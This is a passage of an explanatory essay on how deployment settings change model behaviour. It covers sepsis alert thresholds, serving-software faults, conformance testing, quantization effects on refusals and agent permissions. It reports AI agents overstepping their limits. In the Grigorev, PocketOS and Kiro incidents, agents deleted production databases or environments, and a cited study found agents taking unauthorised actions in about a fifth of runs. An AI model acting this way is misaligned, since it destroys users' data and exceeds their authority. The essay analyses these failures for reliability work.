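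Kamran and colleagues then found a more serious problem when they counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Any of these orders can be a sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis. In 77,582 Michigan stays, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions, which no installer could have corrected by moving the threshold.

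The model's performance also varied by hospital. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities compared it at nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures collected in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

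Even at the best of the nine hospitals, the model scored below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. That part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the model, including the definition of sepsis used for Epic's figures. The differences between hospitals came largely from their patients, not from configuration. The installers' mistake was to turn on alerts without checking how the model and the threshold performed on those patients.

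### The retrained version

Epic released a second version in 2022 and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before use, as STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each retrained it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It lost little accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors acted, so Epic appears to have largely fixed the problem that Kamran and colleagues found.

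The thresholds still didn't transfer. Wong and colleagues worked out which score each site would need to use to catch 60% of its sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the system would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and staff would have noticed only that it sent few alerts.

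MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's prevalence but a higher PPV, the opposite of the pattern at the two imaginary hospitals. The formula still holds, but per-patient specificity also differed, probably because patients received different numbers of scores. When each score was judged separately, with a four-hour horizon, specificity was 96% at both sites. But the typical Michigan patient received 93 scores and the typical MetroHealth patient 11, so a healthy patient at Michigan had many more chances to set off a false alarm. A developer can quote specificity per score or per patient, and a hospital that mistakes the first for the second will badly underestimate how many alerts it will get.

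One threshold can also perform differently across age groups within a single hospital network. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version without local training at three hospitals near Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic had recommended for a first evaluation. It missed 65% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 33% among those over 69, but in the older group it raised false alarms for almost a third of the patients without sepsis.

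### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a hospital decides that missing one case is as bad as w false alarms. For a patient whose probability of sepsis is p, staying silent has an expected cost of p × w, and raising an alert has an expected cost of 1 − p. The alert is worth raising when p × w is greater than 1 − p, which means:

p > 1 / (1 + w)

If a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, the hospital should set the alert threshold at a 5% risk. If a missed case is only as bad as four false alarms, the threshold should be 20%.

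The formula gives a probability, but the hospital has to enter a score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 from the second version of Epic's sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital needs results from its own patients to convert the probability into a score.

Without showing the scores to staff, Dutta and colleagues collected such results for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. About 2.9% of the patients had sepsis. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of the cases with a PPV of 11%, while a higher threshold that caught 60% had a PPV of 20%. For every 10,000 encounters, the lower threshold would therefore catch about 240 cases and raise 1,870 false alarms, compared with about 175 cases and 700 false alarms at the higher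 one.

Lowering the threshold finds 65 more cases but adds 1,170 false alarms, or 18 for each extra case. This is worthwhile only if missing a case is worse than 18 false alarms. The PPV of 11% makes the change look better than it is, because it averages the extra alerts, only about 5% of which are correct, with the more accurate alerts at higher scores.

The net benefit of a threshold, compared with having no alerts at all, is the number of cases caught minus the number of false alarms divided by w. For the same 10,000 encounters it comes to:

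| A missed case is as bad as | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 false alarms | 178 | 152 |
| 10 false alarms | 53 | 105 |
| 4 false alarms | −228 | 0 |

In the last row, the lower threshold does more harm than good, and the higher one does as much harm as good. Dutta and colleagues similarly found a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms matter little.

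The hardest part of setting an alert threshold is deciding which alerts to count as successes. An alert doesn't help if doctors are already treating the patient. In the 2021 Michigan study, the first version of Epic's sepsis model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Epic cited those 183 in the model's defence, and they are the right patients to count. A hospital that credits the model with all 843 will overestimate the benefit of alerts and set its threshold too low.

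### When staff stop answering

The cost calculation also assumes that every false alarm costs the same and that staff respond to every alert, but each false alarm makes staff a little less likely to take the next alert seriously. Suppose staff at Mass General Brigham act on 50% of alerts at the lower threshold and 90% at the higher one (both rates are invented). They would then act on 120 real cases at the lower threshold and about 158 at the higher one, so the lower threshold would help fewer patients despite its higher sensitivity.

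The first Epic sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% might be a reasonable compromise between alert fatigue and better decisions. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, the second version's PPV never rose above 50% at any threshold, so a hospital that required 60% could not use it for alerts.

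A hospital can instead reduce the work of responding to each alert. Wong and colleagues suggest using the score to put patients on a watchlist, where staff would review four to eight alerts for each case that develops during the stay. Epic's distinction between a rapid response team and ward staff also makes sense, since a team whose job is to check patients can tolerate more false alarms than a nurse with other work.

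Hospitals also mute repeated alerts, but the evidence for this conflicts. Wong and colleagues recommend it because they calculated that muting alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the total, though the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues tried the same eight hours on their data and found that the AUROC, measured one prediction at a time, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert that counts as false, and the muting then hides the alerts closer to onset. Muting may do no harm if a nurse keeps watching the patient after the first alert, but if the nurse dismisses it, the system sends no more alerts during the hours when treatment would help most.

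## Running the same model with the wrong format or parameters

Unlike a hospital that sets an alert threshold, someone installing a language model may never see many of its settings, because another program fills them in. Companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of some models as files that anyone can download. To run them, an installer needs *serving software*, which loads the weights, formats the input and returns the output. Two installations with identical weights can still give different answers.

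### From weights to an answer

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. The serving software does everything else, starting with using a *chat template* to turn the conversation into a single sequence. The template puts markers around each message to show who wrote it, and adds a marker at the end to open the assistant's turn. Each model learned a particular format in training, but a sequence in another format is still valid input, so the software reports no error.

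Next, the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

With only two candidates, scoring 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Another parameter, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and drops the rest.

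The precision of the model's numbers also matters. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and an installer can save memory by rounding each one to 4 bits, which leaves sixteen possible values. This is called *quantization*. The software may also round its cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Finally, a model that uses a tool writes its request as text, which a parser has to find and turn into a call to another program.

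In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the serving software alone changes a model's benchmark scores. They kept the weights, precision and hardware the same, applied the chat template themselves and always took the highest-scoring token. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, results from the best and worst programs were within six points of each other. But one DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems on the reference software and 61.9% on the popular program Ollama. They traced such gaps partly to optimisations that change the rounding and partly to default settings that adjust the token scores. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) found that two ways of calling the same software library gave identical results under fixed deterministic settings, but differed in 19 of 33 comparisons when each used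 its own defaults.

### How Kimi K2 lost its tool calls

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. vLLM is a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of getting the two to work together. On Moonshot's test set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The first installation on vLLM made 248, and 218 of those were valid.

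The main cause was a dropped argument. The engineer found it by applying the chat template outside vLLM and sending the finished text to the model, which made most of the failures disappear. When the argument add_generation_prompt is set, the function that applies Kimi's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Moonshot's code accepted this argument through a catch-all for extra parameters instead of listing it by name. For security, vLLM passes only the arguments that a function lists by name, so it dropped this one without a warning. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of starting a reply. An integrator could have found this earlier through fault injection, by removing the argument on purpose and checking whether an error or warning appeared.

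Empty messages caused another problem. When an assistant calls a tool without writing anything to the user, its message in the conversation history is an empty string. vLLM converted this string into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template could handle only strings, so it pasted the list into the prompt as program code, including the brackets.

The vLLM parser was also too strict. In Moonshot's format, each tool call has an identifier such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". The parser required the full stop, so it discarded these otherwise valid calls. The model tended to write the short form after reading a conversation in which another system had used it. This didn't happen on Moonshot's own service, which renames old identifiers before the model reads them.

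Moonshot listed the dropped argument by name and changed its template to accept lists as well as strings. The engineer submitted a patch that lets vLLM pass standard template arguments, and proposed a more tolerant parser. Either side could have fixed the dropped argument without the other. Anyone running the model was also advised to rename old identifiers, as Moonshot does.

After the repairs, about a quarter of the calls were still invalid, compared with none on Moonshot's service. The account gives 1,007 valid calls in its table but 971 in its text, and it gives both 318 and 316 for invalid calls. The pairs add up to 1,325 and 1,287, so they may come from different runs. The model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request, such as an image generator. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents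 the model from producing the name of an unavailable tool, but vLLM had no equivalent.

The installer is harder to blame for this last gap, which the engineer calls a known hallucination problem in the model. Moonshot got its perfect score by running the model with the Enforcer, which was not part of the download. An installer who expected the same score from the weights alone was mistaken, because no chat template could have closed the gap.

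### Failures that produce no error message

The broken vLLM installation returned responses to 3,997 of the 4,000 requests, the same number as after the repairs. An operator who watched only for failed requests would have seen no difference.

The best available figures on configuration faults come from *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which classified all 156 high-severity incidents in a large Microsoft model-serving system between April and June 2025. It attributed 25 of them (16%) to model configuration. About four-fifths of these involved missing or wrong headers (the metadata sent with a request), and the rest involved invalid output. The serving engine itself caused 94 incidents (60%), mostly by timing out or running out of resources. Misconfigured deployment templates caused about eight more incidents, which the paper counted under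 infrastructure. Including those would raise configuration's share to about 21%.

Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents. But all 156 had an HTTP error code, which a server sends when a request fails. The 16% is therefore a share of visible failures, and a fault like Kimi K2's would probably not have been counted. *Ekka* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing silent faults, with a benchmark of 17 real cases from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. In one case, the software loaded part of a vision model's weights incorrectly.

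### Conformance tests

When such a fault produces no error message, engineers usually find it by comparing the installation with one that works. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on competition maths problems at several hosts, requesting "high" reasoning effort from each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the model scored 93.3% at six hosts and 80% at Microsoft Azure. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request got medium effort. After Azure fixed this, the model scored 93.3% there too.

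Willison argued that developers should publish a conformance suite, and then learned that OpenAI had added a compatibility test for this model. A *conformance test* checks whether an installation behaves as the developer's own reference installation does. Moonshot has built a larger one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported odd benchmark scores for the K2 Thinking model, and wrong sampling parameters explained many of them. Moonshot made its own service insist on a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. It then found that other hosts' results still often differed from its own. The verifier has six checks:

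| Check | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A host that doesn't enforce the required parameters, such as temperature; the host must pass this check first |
| OCRBench (reading text in pictures) | Broken image handling, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about varied images) | Faults in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Cache bugs and rounding damage that appear only in long answers |
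| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls made at the wrong time or in an invalid form |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | Faults that show up when an agent does a whole job |

Running all the tests in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A company that hosts the model can reasonably do that before an update, but it is a lot to ask of a customer who only wants to know whether the service is working properly today. Moonshot left SWE-Bench out of the public release because it needs a separate sandbox. Because the questions are public, a dishonest host could also recognise them and send them to a better installation.

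### Testing whether two services run the same model

Customers can use a cheaper kind of test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests the null hypothesis that, on a chosen set of prompts, the host's answers come from the same probability distribution as the reference model's. Sampling is random, so two answers to one prompt can differ even when the null hypothesis is true. The customer therefore collects many answers from both the host and the reference model and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

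The measure they use is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two host answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a host answer)

Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to some prompt 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the host's model says "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two host answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and a host answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the percentages were equal. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions where both have the same token. To judge whether the MMD is too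 large to be chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results may no longer hold, because the services have had more than two years to change. Later researchers have built on the method.

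Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test to be hard for a dishonest host to recognise. They send each prompt to the host only once, generate many answers on their own copy of the model, and rank the host's answer among them by how probable its tokens are. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

Both methods can react to harmless-looking additions, such as the system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that many hosts add to every request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such prompts led the MMD test to reject the genuine model 67% of the time and the rank test 53% of the time. The paper's own method, which offers a model several equivalent tools for a task and records which one it picks, wrongly rejected the genuine model 7% of the time. The paper treats these rejections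 as false accusations, which is right if the auditor wants to know whether the host swapped the model. But a customer who wants to know whether the installation behaves like the developer's might be glad to learn about the extra instructions.

The most recent audit, *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, August 2026), tested six third-party services running a DeepSeek model, with DeepSeek's official service as a control. It sent each of 12 fixed prompts to every service 50 times and compared the frequencies of the one-token answers with the official probabilities. All six third-party services differed from those probabilities, while the official service matched them.

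Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the hosts had changed the weights, the precision or some other setting, and the result covers only those 12 prompts during one period. A difference also doesn't mean worse answers, as its size had little detectable association with accuracy on hard science questions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that switching the serving software changed about 52% of a model's texts, while rerunning the same software changed 0.86%. Reusing cached results for shared openings also changed about half of the texts, yet average accuracy on the tested task barely changed. With enough samples, an equality test will find differences too small to matter.

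The effect may be different on long tasks. At one host, Wu and colleagues found that the pass rate on command-line tasks was 82.6% in the quarter of tasks that used the model least and 13.6% in the quarter that used it most. Occasional large deviations could explain this difference, because a long task gives them more chances to occur. Timeouts and the way the host handles tools could also explain it, and the audit and the tasks ran at different times.

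### Effects on refusals

Scores for maths and tool calls don't show whether an installation still refuses harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of small models and number formats. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of rounding weights to 4 bits. An installer who checked only answer quality would probably have approved all nine.

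Rounding does not always weaken refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals), down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the lower rate is not clearly an improvement. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, and the copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original.

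Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights, and the average effect was close to zero. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and the number of bits is a poor guide to it. This may explain why the two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 21 to 23 points less often in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions. The studies used different prompts and different conversions. Both found that a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M changed refusals very little. Kaya concludes that an installer has to compare each converted copy with its original.

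Rounding the cache can also change which prompts a model refuses, even when its overall refusal rate hardly moves. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful prompts. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused. Those were about 7% of all the prompts, so it must have started refusing another 5% or so. Some of this is noise, since Kaya found that even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates stayed about the same, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B's overall refusal rate dropped from 72.8% to 13.4%.

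Other settings have smaller or less certain effects. In Pape and colleagues' tests, one DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between serving programs. Processing several users' requests together, which hosts do to save money, can also change whether a model refuses. But after checking apparent changes by hand, Kadadekar (2026) put the rate of genuine ones at about 0.16% in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. The choice of model can matter more than these settings. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models at 16 bits refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a wider gap than rounding caused in any of them.

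There is less evidence about chat templates. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a misuse monitor that did no better than chance because its model, run with the default template, used up its whole output allowance on reasoning before giving a score. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that the template used while training a small model to imitate a larger one affects the small model's later refusals. But they ran all the finished models with the standard template, so their result does not measure the effect of an installer choosing the wrong template.

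### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

Moonshot and vLLM had to discover each other's assumptions. Anthropic did not have that difficulty with Claude Code, its programming agent, because it builds both the model and the product around it. Users still complained in March and April 2026 that the agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The service that other companies use to reach the models directly was unaffected.

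On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking had made the program appear frozen. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

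InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three problems. That is too harsh about the lower effort setting, because the tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and Anthropic judged the extra speed worth it. Users disagreed, though most kept the default.

The tests missed both the caching bug and the effect of the word limits. The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the word limits. A 3% drop showed up in one test only later, when Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set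 of tests. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to test each model broadly whenever it changes the instructions, and to release risky changes gradually. These measures depend partly on people noticing problems, as Claude Code's users did. One user quoted by InfoQ, worried about the agent handing work to a smaller model, said quality drops are obvious in interactive use, but "in automated pipelines they're silent until 3 tasks downstream".

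## Agents given the wrong tools and permissions

The three changes to Claude Code made its work worse. The damage bad work can do depends on an agent's permissions, because much of an agent's output consists of commands that other computers carry out.

### How an agent is wired

The scaffold around the model, which many developers call a harness, first sends the model the task and a description of what each tool does and what arguments it takes. When the model requests a tool, the scaffold applies its approval settings, which can let the request run, block it or hold it until a person approves. A request that runs usually carries a *credential*, such as a password or an API token (a string of characters that proves one program is allowed to use another). The scaffold then returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step.

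An integrator can make a mistake at any of these points. A tool's description doesn't limit what the tool can do, so a tool labelled "clean up test data" will delete customers' records if the integrator connected it to the live database. A service that receives a valid credential usually can't check which task the request is for. A tool that runs commands can access everything the user's account can access on the computer, including files that hold other credentials.

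*Least privilege* is the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. Suppose an agent has to add up last month's sales, which means reading one table in a database of 40. If its password allows reading and writing everywhere, the agent can also read the other 39 tables and write to all 40. This extra access does no harm as long as the agent doesn't use it, so the installation depends on an assumption of use about the agent's behaviour. If the password only allows reading the sales table, the integrator doesn't need that assumption.

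The tools and permissions an ordinary program needs are fairly easy to list, because a programmer wrote its steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the integrator has to guess what it will need, and granting more access causes fewer interruptions.

### How Alexey Grigorev lost a production database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev gives an unusually full account of such a failure, involving an agent whose access he had granted himself. Grigorev teaches data engineering courses through DataTalks.Club, an online community. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a separate website to AWS when the agent deleted the courses' database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

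He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a record of the real resources it manages. The command "plan" lists the changes Terraform would make, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" deletes every resource listed in the state file.

Grigorev decided to add the new site to the course platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep the two apart. At about 10 p.m. on February 26, he let the agent run plan and then apply. He had recently changed computers, and the state file, Terraform's record of existing infrastructure, was still on the old one. Terraform therefore started building everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

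Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the course platform, but Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would switch to "terraform destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. He thought this was logical and let it run. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

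The deleted database had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, and its automatic snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Different settings could have interrupted this sequence at several points, and so could the agent:

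| What happened | Setting that would have helped | What the agent could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The new site shared the course platform's setup | A separate AWS account for each | It did advise separation, and Grigorev overruled it |
| Terraform ran without its state file | A state file stored online, which any computer would use | Question a plan that built everything from nothing |
| The older state file replaced the current one | No permission to write files | Unpack the archive in another folder and only compare |
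| "Destroy" deleted the platform | Deletion protection, or a credential that cannot delete databases | List what the command would delete, and stop at the database |
| The snapshots went with the database | Backups outside Terraform's control | Check for an independent backup first |

The agent's reason for using "destroy" applied to the duplicates, but it applied equally to the course platform, which Terraform also managed. The command was safe only if the state file listed nothing but duplicates, and the agent had made that condition false by swapping the files.

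An approval prompt might not have saved the database. Grigorev's timeline describes the command that deleted it as "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's usual request for a typed "yes". But he had read the agent's explanation and agreed with it, so he would probably have typed "yes" to a prompt that showed only the command. A list of the resources about to be deleted would have been more useful. He had caught the first mistake an hour earlier by reading a list of that kind.

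Grigorev writes that "this incident was my fault". That is fair regarding the access and the missing safeguards. But he had told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and it changed both the deletion method and the state file, apparently without checking that it would still delete only those.

### Two accounts of the AWS Cost Explorer interruption

Amazon has been much less willing to blame its agent, even in part. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by AWS customers. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make some changes in mid-December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension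 of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The misconfigured control was a role (a named set of permissions), and Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, AWS's spending tracker, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it.

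These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon's published statement doesn't mention whether Kiro deleted anything, and the company told reporters it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The misconfigured role made it possible to delete the environment, but it doesn't explain the decision to do so. An engineer with the same role could have made that decision, but to call the agent's part a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that an engineer was about as likely to make it.

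Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that users configure which actions it may take. So either somebody had relaxed that setting or somebody approved the deletion. It is unclear from Amazon's account which happened, and the two faults need different fixes. Among other changes, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which is the second approval that the Financial Times's sources said was missing.

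Amazon and the newspaper disagree more directly about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". The dispute resumed in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on later outages. An internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was gone by the time of the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Whether "user error" is a fair name for such cases depends on who was responsible as well as on what caused them.

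### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. One request then deleted the production database and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

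Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed but Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts may be partly right. Railway describes tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, which restrict where a token works. A token limited to staging would have protected the production data. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and Railway doesn't say that a project token could have allowed that while forbidding deletions.

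*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) calls the credential an AWS key, but Crane and Railway, who are better sources, both describe a Railway token. Crane wrote his post before the data was recovered, when he had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway have both since confirmed the recovery.

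The agent had standing instructions against destructive actions. The one it later quoted banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover a request to Railway. When asked why it had acted, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what produced its behaviour. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", a conclusion that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. Long sessions can also push such instructions out of the model's context.

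### How often agents use access they shouldn't

These are purely installation errors only if a well-built agent keeps to its task even when it has too much access. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, a musician asks the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. Sending the whole data export, which includes unreleased recordings and guest lists, would go beyond what the musician authorised.

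They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three scaffolds. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something on the unauthorised list. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority. The overall rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%).

Zhang and colleagues started from known failures, put some pressure on the agent in every task and deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, so their result doesn't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure was a malicious instruction planted by a third party. Attacks don't explain the result, though, because on 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an inconvenient procedure, and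 in 17.6% under malicious ones. *SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate, 19.51%, in 10,000 runs of programming agents on harmless requests, but its scenarios were also designed to draw out this behaviour.

Every agent in the study had the same access, but the rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. The choice of model therefore matters, which counts against the view that installation alone explains the problem. The results also count against the view that a better model would solve it, because even in the best configuration the agent overstepped in about one run in ten.

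An overstep needs both an opening and an agent that takes it, so its rate is roughly the share of tasks with an opening multiplied by the share of openings the agent uses. Suppose that 100 tasks all leave an opening and the agent uses 19.2% of them. An integrator who closes three-quarters of the openings cuts the oversteps from about 19 to 5. A developer who brings the agent down to 10.5% cuts them to about 10 or 11. Together they get to between two and three. (This assumes that the agent is equally likely to use any opening.)

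Restricting an agent's credentials can't prevent every unauthorized action. The musician's agent needs permission to send email, and the same permission lets it send both performance dates and guest lists. Least privilege can limit which tools an agent uses, but whether the user has authorized an action often depends on what the agent puts into the tool.

### What the remedies cost

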